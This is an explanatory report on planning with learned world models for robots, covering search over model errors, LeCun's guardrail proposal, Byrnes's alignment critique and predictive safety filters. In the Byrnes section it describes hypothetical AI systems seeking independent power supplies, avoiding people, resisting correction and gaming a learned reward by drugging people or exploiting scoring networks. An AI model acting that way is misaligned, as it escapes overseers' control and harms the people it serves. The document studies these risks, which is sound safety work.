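With 20 trials per task, these rates are only approximate. The planner did better at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it, although picking it up requires a grasp. The comparison also leaves out stronger policies. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025), Terver, Yang, LeCun and colleagues credit vision-language-action models with the state of the art in manipulation. Assran and colleagues tested Octo, which is of this type, but not newer models such as Physical Intelligence's π series.

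They also ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2-AC needs up to 18 actions for that task, which take nearly five minutes to plan.

Replanning corrected some of the model's errors. In one test the correct move was 10 cm, but the planner scored a move of about 5 cm as best. An arm that replanned after each move and always covered half the remaining distance would still approach its goal, with 5 cm left after one move and 2.5 cm after two. In all three reaching tests that Assran and colleagues describe in detail, the arm came within 4 cm of its goal.

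The model also has to infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are for the robot, and the directions it infers rotate as the camera moves around the table. If they are off by 30°, a robot arm that starts 10 cm from the goal is still 5.2 cm away after its first move and 2.7 cm away after its second. At 60° the arm never gets closer, and at larger angles it moves away. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. They suggest that the robot could instead make random moves, compare them with the moves the model inferred and correct the rotation, much as a refinery runs a step test, but they did not do this in their experiments.

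### Smaller models and simulated tasks

Most other evidence comes from simulations. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor on top of DINOv2, an existing image encoder, and used the cross-entropy method to minimize the squared distance to the goal. Their main test of contact between objects was Push-T, in which the planner pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 30% for a planner using DreamerV3, a world model that normally learns from rewards but had none here. DINO-WM also succeeded in 92% to 98% of trials on a simulated arm and two navigation tasks.

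Performance depended heavily on the training data. The success rate on Push-T rose from 8% with 200 recordings to 92% with 18,500. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on four block shapes and tested it on two new ones, it succeeded only 34% of the time.

Maes and colleagues made the model much smaller. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, learns its encoder and predictor together and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. The main differences affect planning time:

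| | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers representing an image | 75,264 | 360,448 | 192 |
| Candidates per round | 100 | 800 | 300 |
| Rounds | 10 | 10 | 10 or 30 |
| Time to find a plan | 53 seconds | 16 seconds | under 1 second |

These times come from different computers and tasks. In their own comparison, Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel was up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It also did better on Push-T, but slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated arm. It did worst on the simplest task, walking through a door between two rooms, even though a simple readout could recover the agent's position from its representation almost perfectly. Maes and colleagues therefore suspect that the predictor or the search caused the poor result.

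LeWorldModel also gets little feedback in these tests. It plans 25 simulator steps and carries them all out before taking another observation. Because an attempt lasts at most 50 steps, the planner can correct its course only once. A refinery controller would carry out only the first step of its plan and then replan.

Terver and colleagues compared design choices across several simulators and a set of real robot recordings. In their tests, DINO-WM succeeded on Push-T 66% of the time, compared with the 90% reported earlier, and their own best design reached 70%. They averaged over three training runs and several stages of each run, which may explain part of the gap. Their models trained on real recordings did much worse in RoboCasa, a simulator they had not been trained on. The best design reached its target there in 25% of trials and placed an object in 31%. A retrained V-JEPA 2-AC managed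 16% and 33%, although the original had reached every target on the real arms.

### How far ahead a plan can go

Prediction errors grow along a plan because the predictor uses its own output as the next input. If it adds an error of at most δ at each step and multiplies any existing error by at most Λ, the error after H steps is at most

δ × (1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λ^(H−1))

With δ = 1 and Λ = 1.2, the limit on the error is 7.4 after five steps and 26 after ten. Terver and colleagues reduced this growth by also training the predictor on its own earlier predictions. This makes single-step predictions less accurate, but errors grow more slowly from step to step. For example, with δ = 1.3 and Λ = 1.05, the limit is higher after two steps (2.7 instead of 2.2) but lower after ten (16 instead of 26). In their experiments, training on two steps worked best in simulation, and training on six worked best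 on real robot data.

A longer horizon does not necessarily help, even with accurate predictions, because these planners score only the last predicted state. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested this on 16 simulated manipulation tasks, using both a learned model and the simulator as a perfect predictor. It concludes that predictions help a planner only if the goal lies near the end of the predicted trajectory. Maes and colleagues chose goals 25 steps ahead, the same length as their plans, and the Push-T goals in DINO-WM were also reachable within 25 steps. Their success rates therefore apply to goals at distances that suit these planners.

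People have to divide longer tasks into stages. Suppose a picture gets a penalty of 300 if the arm is in the wrong place and another 60 if the cup is. A planner that looks one action ahead will leave the cup behind and move the arm straight to its final position, which cuts the penalty from 360 to 60. Assran and colleagues avoided this by supplying three goal images, which showed the robot grasping the object, carrying it near the destination and putting it down. The program switched images after 4 and 14 actions. By supplying these images, people did the job of the layer that sets targets for a refinery's MPC.

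Some newer designs combine planning with a trained policy. In *Back on Track* (2026), the policy normally controls the robot, and the planner has the nearby goal of returning the robot to a state from which the policy can finish. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* also reports that a world model can improve a vision-language-action policy.

### How a planner exploits model error

A plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and searching for the lowest predicted cost selects for both. Suppose every plan has a true cost of 10, and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will average about 8.5 among 10 plans and 6.8 among 1,000, although the chosen plan's true cost is 10 in both cases.

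If the true costs vary too, searching does find better plans, but the improvement is smaller than predicted. The last two columns of the table assume that true costs also have a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans compared | Predicted cost of the chosen plan if all cost 10 | Predicted cost if true costs vary | True cost if true costs vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
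| 100 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 7.7 |

Half of the predicted improvement is real here, and more search still lowers the true cost. More search is riskier when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose one familiar plan costs 8 and the model predicts it almost perfectly, while 1,000 unfamiliar plans all cost 10 and have the same prediction errors as before. If the planner compares the familiar plan with only 10 of the others, it will usually choose correctly, because the best of the 10 appears to cost 8.5. If it considers all 1,000, the best appears to cost 6.8, so the extra search will almost always lead it to choose a worse plan.

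A real search is less simple because similar plans tend to share errors, so the 8,000 predictions behind one V-JEPA 2-AC action are far from independent. But the cross-entropy method samples each new round of plans near those that scored best in the previous round. If those plans scored well because of a shared error, the method will sample more plans with that error.

Comparing the predicted and actual costs of the chosen plans as the number of candidates increases would measure this most clearly. The robot studies mostly report success rates, which also depend on the search and the goal image, so their evidence is less direct.

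A planner can search by gradient descent, calculating how the predicted cost changes with each action and repeatedly adjusting the plan in the direction that lowers it. Zhou and colleagues compared this with the cross-entropy method, using the same world model and no replanning. Gradient descent succeeded in 28% of trials on Push-T, compared with 86% for the cross-entropy method, and in 22% compared with 80% in a maze. Terver and colleagues also found that gradient methods did poorly on navigation, which they attribute to local minima, plans that any small change makes worse even though much better plans exist. A gradient method did best on tasks where the arm could move directly towards its goal.

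In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) argue that training contributes to the failures of gradient-based planning. A world model learns to predict the next state, but the planner uses it to find a sequence of actions. After the team generated additional training data to reduce this mismatch, gradient-based planning matched or outperformed the cross-entropy method on a range of manipulation and navigation tasks, in 10% of the time. The improvement came from changing the training, so the search method alone cannot explain the earlier failures.

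An ordinary test of prediction accuracy may not reveal the problem. Terver and colleagues report that even models that accurately predict the results of a long series of actions do not always plan well. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) found no statistically detectable difference in planning between models whose mean squared errors differed by a factor of 8.15. Four planners gave equivalent results for the models, and neither longer horizons nor more candidates gave the more accurate model a detectable advantage.

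These findings are compatible because a planner only needs to rank plans correctly. If a model overestimates every plan's cost by 3, its average error is large but the planner makes the same choices. An error of 0.5 that affects only one plan can change the choice. The result in *Learning from World Feedback* is also a reason not to assume that a stronger search always hurts performance more when the model is less accurate.

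### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to keep the planner close to actions in the training data. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were uncommon in that data. *Back on Track* reports that starting the search from patterns in recorded actions reduces exploitation of the world model but does not eliminate it. Restricting the planner this way also rules out unfamiliar actions that would have worked.

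Designers can instead penalize uncertainty. Luo and colleagues did this in commercial cooling systems, basing the penalty on the spread of their ten networks' predictions. In the example above, suppose the model correctly estimates a spread of 0.1 for the familiar plan and 1 for the others. Adding the spread to each prediction raises the familiar plan to 8.1 and the best-looking unfamiliar plan to 7.8, so the planner still usually chooses wrongly. Adding twice the spread gives 8.2 and 8.8, so it usually chooses correctly. With more candidates, the penalty would have to be larger.

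The penalty also depends on a good estimate of uncertainty. If the estimated spread for the unfamiliar plans is 0.3 when the real figure is 1, adding two spreads gives only 7.4, and the planner again chooses a plan because of the model's error. Several networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, which makes their spread misleadingly small. *Learning from World Feedback* argues that model uncertainty fails as a signal of risk, even though the models it compared were well calibrated.

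*PLUME* (2026), which controls a multi-fingered robot hand, warns that scoring plans only by predicted reward can produce over-optimistic plans that exploit model errors. Its model can also estimate how likely a predicted trajectory is, which the planner can use to reject implausible ones. *DexLatentWorld* (2026), also for robot hands, deals with uncertainty during training instead. Its model learns how noisy each part of the reconstructed scene is and gives the noisier parts less weight. One version succeeded in 80% of placing trials in RoboCasa, but this result is not directly comparable with that of Terver and colleagues because the tasks and robots differ.

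Another remedy is to carry out the planner's choices, record what happens and train the model on the results. In the example, about 23 of the 1,000 unfamiliar plans have a predicted cost below 8. If each trial corrected only the prediction for the plan that the robot had tried, the planner would try all 23 before settling on the familiar one. A neural network can learn about similar plans from one trial, so it may need far fewer trials, but correcting its prediction for one plan can also create an error for another. The robot still has to try some bad plans, which is acceptable when it is pushing a plastic block but much less so when a mistake could break something. Lazic and colleagues' experience on Google's server floor suggests training on other data as well, since the model they trained only on moves that looked best had the highest control cost.

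Replanning limits the harm from a bad choice. It raised DINO-WM's success rate from 80% to 98% in the maze, from 74% to 96% on the task with a wall, and from 86% to 90% on Push-T. But it does not remove the cause of the bad choice, so if the robot returns to a similar state and the model has not changed, the planner may repeat the mistake.

Researchers are also training the planner itself. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a network receives a plan's predicted value and the gradient of that value, then proposes a revised plan. The paper tests this with LeWorldModel and another world model. A planner that gets better at finding plans with good predicted values may also get better at finding the model's errors, so this approach still needs one of the other remedies.

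### The parts compared with a refinery controller

The robot planners use the same loop as a refinery MPC, but most of its parts are harder to inspect or correct:

| Part | Refinery MPC | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| State | measured temperatures, flows and pressures | gripper position and 360,448 learned numbers |
| Model | responses measured in plant tests | network with about 300 million parameters |
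| Objective | weighted errors, input changes and limit violations | distance between two representations |
| Limits | inequalities on named variables | maximum size of an action |
| Search | usually finds the best plan for the model | may miss the best plan |
| Use of a new measurement | corrects the state and later predictions | replaces the state |

The model for Shell's catalytic cracker consisted of only 280 step-response coefficients, so an engineer could look through them for a gain with the wrong sign. Nobody can check a world model with 300 million parameters this way, so researchers test its behaviour instead. Terver and colleagues, for example, gave their models two series of actions that differed only in whether the gripper was open or closed before it rose. A good model should predict that the cup rises only when the gripper is closed.

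The difference in the last row of the table affects how the two systems recover from errors. A refinery controller uses its last prediction error to correct the next prediction, while V-JEPA 2-AC encodes the new image and predicts from there without that correction. The error could still serve as a warning. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to another place. It rose less, and not significantly, when an object changed colour.

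A distance between representations also has no adjustable weights for the things people care about. An engineer can make product quality count 625 times as much as temperature, but V-JEPA 2-AC has no number that makes the cup count more than the arm. Their relative weight depends on how the encoder represents them. Near the goal, a small physical error may hardly change the representation. In some of Terver and colleagues' tests, the arm reached the area around its target and then oscillated, because the camera image alone did not show the remaining distance precisely enough. Adding the measured joint and gripper positions to the model and the cost helped.

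The cost also depends only on the final predicted state. Two plans that end in the same picture have the same cost, even if one moves the arm gently and the other swings it close to someone's hand. Designers could add a cost for the intermediate states, but they would first have to express "close to a hand" in terms of the representation.

Limits on the arm's own position are fairly easy to state, because sensors measure it. For anything captured only by the camera, designers need another network to estimate it from the representation, and the representation barely encodes some quantities. In tests with the simulated cube, Maes and colleagues could estimate the gripper's position from LeWorldModel's representation with a correlation of 0.998 between the estimated and true values, but the correlation was only 0.21 for the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis. A planner could therefore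 satisfy a constraint on the estimated angle while the real angle was far outside the limit. Even good estimates have some errors, and a planner that searches thousands of actions may find those whose estimates wrongly fall within the limit.

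## The dispute over safety terms in a learned planner's objective

V-JEPA 2-AC's planning objective doesn't penalize swinging the arm close to someone's hand on the way to its goal. LeCun's full design would add such a penalty through guardrail objectives, which also score the predicted states along the way. He argues that these objectives can make a planner safe by construction, but several AI safety researchers reply that nobody yet knows how to write them.

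### LeCun's case for guardrails

In his Harvard slides, LeCun describes guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner searches for the actions with the lowest value of

task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of all predicted states

LeCun puts guardrails at every level of his planning hierarchy, so they apply both to the plan for reaching the airport and to the plan for getting down to the street. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* (2025), he proposed on LinkedIn that AI systems should be hardwired to act only to achieve the goals people set, and only within their guardrails.

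The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* (2025) lists LeCun's examples of safety terms, which range from subservience to humans and empathy to simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares these terms to the instincts that animals evolved. He was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would not work.

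LeCun contrasts his design with language models, which produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000. He concludes that nobody can make such models controllable without a major redesign. But the formula holds only if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. The second condition fails when a language model finds and corrects its mistakes, as a planner does when it replans from a new measurement.

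LeCun suggests getting the objectives right through trial and error in sandboxed systems. He adds that people already have experience designing objectives for others through making laws.

He is right that the objective gives designers direct influence over a planner, since they can add a term and change its next action without retraining anything. However, the planner minimizes the predicted guardrail cost. The real outcome is safe only if the prediction is right, the term detects the danger and its weight is large enough. The trained policy in his hybrid design can also act without planning, and then no guardrail checks its actions.

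### Choices the design leaves open

A safety rule that is only a penalty term in the planner's objective works like a soft constraint in a refinery controller. It holds only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than what the planner can gain by doing so. Refinery engineers can estimate that gain from prices and their model of the plant, but for a general assistant it depends on whatever task someone sets next.

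The weight on a safety term may also change. LeCun's 2022 position paper describes the intrinsic cost, a hard-wired part of the objective, as immutable and closed to outside modification, but says another module, the configurator, may modulate it to produce different behaviour at different times. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains that the configurator prepares the cost and the other modules for each task.

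In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), Ivan Vendrov points out that this makes the configurator the only way people can change the system's motivations. LeCun suggests keeping the modulation simple, perhaps by adjusting only the relative weights of a few built-in drives. Vendrov notes that LeCun does not specify the guardrail terms or how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

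Suppose a kitchen robot gets a penalty of 100 for carrying a knife within half a metre of a person and a penalty of 20 for waiting until the person leaves, so it waits. If the configurator reduces the first penalty to 10 because the task is cooking, the robot walks past the person. Designers could prevent this by setting a minimum weight, but they can't fix every term at a high value, since a robot that treats all knives as dangerous cannot cook.

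The slides also leave open whether the planner should plan for the average outcome or the worst one. If there is a 1% chance that someone will step into the robot's path, and the guardrail penalty for that is 500, the average penalty is only 5 and the robot goes ahead. If it plans for the worst case, it waits, but it would also wait whenever a person could conceivably appear, so someone has to decide which possibilities it should consider.

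The timing of predictions also matters, because guardrails score predicted states, not the movement between them. V-JEPA 2-AC can move the robot arm about 13 cm in one action, so a term that scored only the end of each action could fail to penalize a movement that hits a hand halfway through.

### Byrnes's critique

The most detailed reply to LeCun is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes accepts much of the architecture and thinks a safe version may be possible. He objects to the intrinsic cost, for which LeCun's paper gives only brief suggestions. These include pain, hunger, curiosity, enjoying people's company, and finding other people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant.

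Byrnes argues that some of these drives work against human control. If a system wants to avoid a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure a power supply that nobody else controls. A curious system has a similar reason to avoid people who might give it nothing interesting to do. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals make power and self-preservation useful. Byrnes argues that removing hunger and curiosity would not solve the problem, since even a goal such as designing a better solar cell can have the same effect.

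The social drives are meant to counteract this. Because LeCun doesn't explain how to program them, Byrnes works out a version himself:

1. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame for human company, interaction, joy, praise and pain.
2. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it.
3. They train a neural network to predict the score from any frame.
4. They freeze this network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

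Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they thank it for continuing. Each frame might get full marks for company, interaction, joy and praise, and a zero for pain. He guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely, though not necessarily this exact one, and he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

The technical difficulty is that two networks have to judge situations unlike any in their training data. The frozen network has to score new scenes correctly, and the critic, which is trained to predict future costs, has to judge plans that nobody has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because its search for low costs leads it towards the networks' errors, as it does with errors in a world model. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI that likes watching happy people learns to edit films and finds a strange visual texture that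 scores better than any real person.

LeCun's choice of search method could make it easier for the planner to find such errors. Meta AI describes all the modules as differentiable, so the planner can search by gradient descent. Researchers use the same kind of calculation to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misjudges them. An AI controlling a robot arm can change an image only by moving things, so it has less freedom to create such inputs than an AI that edits video, which can change every pixel.

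One defence is to penalize plans that take the system far from its training data. Byrnes sees some promise in this but warns that the obvious versions would also stop the AI from learning new things or doing research. That would be a serious problem for the human-level systems LeCun wants to build, though it would matter little for a robot arm that stacks cups.

LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about priorities. Byrnes thinks researchers should stop other work on the architecture until they have solved this problem, because they might otherwise learn to build powerful selfish systems before they know how to prevent them. LeCun expects to refine the guardrails through testing as the systems improve. His approach fits a refinery, where a bad weight usually costs money and an operator can turn the controller off. It is much harder to defend for a system that could prevent people from correcting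 it, and much of their disagreement is about whether such a system is likely.

Byrnes and LeCun also draw opposite conclusions about safety from the distinction between large language models and planners. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes argues that algorithms which choose actions by reinforcement learning or search would tend to produce "ruthless, callous" general AI. He excludes today's large language models because they still get most of their abilities from imitating human text. LeCun wants to replace those models with planners, partly because he considers planners safer.

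### Whether a planner is easier to inspect

Vendrov makes a case for LeCun's design that does not depend on the guardrails. A planner with a separate model and cost acts for an identifiable reason, which is that it predicted the action would lead to a low-cost state. If people can understand the model's predictions, they can check a plan for catastrophic states before the system carries it out, whereas a trained policy has no explicit plan to check.

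The separation also helps after an accident, for example when a robot arm hits a person's hand and engineers have a record of the plan it was following.

| What the record contains | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| a prediction that the arm would miss the hand | world model | train on more movements near hands |
| predicted contact with almost no guardrail cost | the network that recognizes danger | train it on better labels |
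| predicted contact at a cost of 10, with 20 saved on the task | weight | raise the guardrail's weight |
| predicted contact at a high cost, when a cheaper plan existed | search | consider more plans |

With a trained policy, the engineers would know only that a certain image had produced a certain movement. Byrnes accepts part of this argument. In the comments on his post, he writes that it helps to know where the world model and the critic are and what each does, even if both are unreadable masses of numbers.

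However, the engineers can use the table only if they know whether the model predicted contact, and they need another network to read that from the model's representation. If that network fails in the same cases as the guardrail, the engineers will conclude that the model predicted no contact and will repair the wrong part. Quantities that the representation barely contains, such as the gripper's rotation in LeWorldModel, are even harder to check.

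The meaning of a guardrail's input can also change. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that the intrinsic cost probably takes the world model's internal representation as input instead of raw images, and Byrnes asked how a fixed cost could work if that representation keeps changing. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, the distance to the nearest person and the brightness of the room. If further training gradually swapped their positions, the model could predict just as well as before, but the fixed guardrail would now treat brightness as distance. In a bright room, it would classify a nearby person as far away.

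Assran and colleagues kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed while training the predictor, which prevents this kind of drift but stops the encoder from learning to recognize new things. Another reader suggested updating the world model slowly enough for people and safety checks to keep up, perhaps with little change over five years. That would conflict with LeCun's aim to build systems that adapt quickly.

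Even a good danger detector can fail when a planner searches many plans for the best one that the detector lets through. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates 8,000 candidate plans for each action. If 2,000 of them are dangerous and a detector catches 99% of those, 20 still pass. If the dangerous plans are also the quickest, because they pass close to a person instead of going around, the planner will choose one of those 20 and the robot will carry it out.

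The modules may also not be fully separate. Vendrov warns that if engineers train the whole system together, the world model or configurator could start to learn policies of its own. V-JEPA 2-AC largely avoids this because its networks learned only to predict. Vendrov expects safety to depend on how simple drives interact with a powerful model, which designers cannot predict. He compares the necessary testing to the work on self-driving cars. By his rule of thumb, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, costs ten times as much as the last, so some companies would be tempted to stop early.

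### A filter that requires a way out

Control engineers have developed a way to enforce a limit without putting it in the planner's objective. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) describe it in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*. The filter receives a proposed action from any source, such as a neural network, a planner or a person. It then solves

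minimize (action − proposed action)²

subject to a condition: after this action, there must be a backup plan that stays within every limit and ends in a state known to be safe. If the proposed action meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that does.

The car from the section on recursive feasibility is an example of this effect. It can brake at up to 2 m/s², and a learned planner now repeatedly commands it to accelerate towards the wall at 1 m/s².

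| Distance and speed | Proposed action | Action after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m, 10 m/s | accelerate at 1 m/s² | accelerate at 1 m/s² |
| 31.5 m, 11 m/s | accelerate at 1 m/s² | brake at 1.75 m/s² |
| 21.4 m, 9.2 m/s | accelerate at 1 m/s² | brake at 2 m/s² |

The filter passes the first request because the car could still stop afterwards. From the third row on, the filter applies full braking until the car stops at the wall. The planner cannot override the filter by assigning a huge value to arriving early, because the filter's calculation doesn't include the planner's objective.

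The proof is the same as for recursive feasibility, except that the backup plan replaces the controller's own plan. It holds however bad the proposals are, but it assumes that the filter has the correct state and that its model's errors stay within a stated bound. The filter should therefore have its own simple model. If it shares the planner's learned world model, it can miss the same errors that caused the planner's bad proposals.

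The method has worked on hardware. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) used it to keep a miniature remote-controlled car on its track while people, and a neural network trained to imitate driving, drove it aggressively. A track's limits are easy to write as inequalities, but people's movements are harder to bound. If a hand can move at 2 m/s and an arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the filter has to keep them apart by at least 0.6 m plus the distance the arm travels while stopping, which would prevent a robot from handing someone a cup.

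### Filters that learn what to avoid from images

Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are easy to recognize but hard to write down as a limit. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) moved the safety filter into the representation of a learned world model and replaced the written limit with a classifier trained to recognize failures there.

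The classifier alone would act too late, because a bag may be beyond saving before anything falls out. The method therefore also has to find the states from which failure is no longer avoidable. Let m(z) be the classifier's safety margin in state z, negative if the state is a failure, and let f(z, a) be the state the model predicts after action a. The value of a state is

V(z) = min [ m(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) ]

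V is the smallest margin m that the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the car, m is the distance to the wall, and V equals the spare distance described in the section on recursive feasibility. When the car is 22 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, m is 22 but V is −3, so the filter rejects any action that leads to that state.

If the classifier, the world model and V were exact, a positive value would mean that the system can stay safe indefinitely. In the robot version, all three are learned approximations, so this guarantee does not carry over. The evidence for the filter comes from experiments in which Nakamura and his co-authors used it to keep a real robot arm from spilling a bag or toppling cluttered objects, both when a trained policy controlled the arm and when a person did.

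The filter may still classify an unfamiliar danger as safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) address this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, which includes tests on a real robot arm. Their filter treats high uncertainty in the world model as a hazard in itself and steers away from it. They set the uncertainty threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of familiar cases. With 99 such cases, for example, engineers could set the threshold at the 95th smallest uncertainty, and a new case of the same kind would exceed it at most 5% of the time.

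That figure limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses. That depends on whether the model is uncertain about them. *Learning from World Feedback* found that uncertainty was a poor signal of risk in its own planning tests, which is a reason to doubt that the filter would catch these dangers reliably.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for more than a filter in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want developers to supply three things:

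- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what the developers do not know
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check

This world model has to be explicit enough for people to examine and for a program to reason about, whereas LeCun's is a network that learns to predict well enough for planning.

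The proof applies only to what the model covers. Suppose a verifier proves that, if the model is right, the chance of a serious accident is at most one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, and nothing more is known about that case, the overall bound is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it. Dalrymple and his co-authors therefore want the model to include a range of possibilities instead of a single best guess. A proof for the car would have to hold for every braking strength it might have on a wet or dry road.

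Aviation has a small example of all three parts. ACAS X advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions, using a table computed in advance. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes the motion of two aircraft with simple equations, defines how far apart they must stay, and proves in which situations the advice is safe, under precise assumptions. It also reports cases where the version of ACAS X then in development gave advice that conflicted with this theorem.

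The specification was short because everyone agrees what a collision is. Nobody has a comparable definition of empathy or subservience, so specifying LeCun's broader guardrails would run into the problem Byrnes describes. LeCun's low-level rules are better candidates for specification. Engineers could define "don't swing a knife near people" as a minimum distance, but a proof would still need a model of how people move and a reliable way to detect them in camera images.
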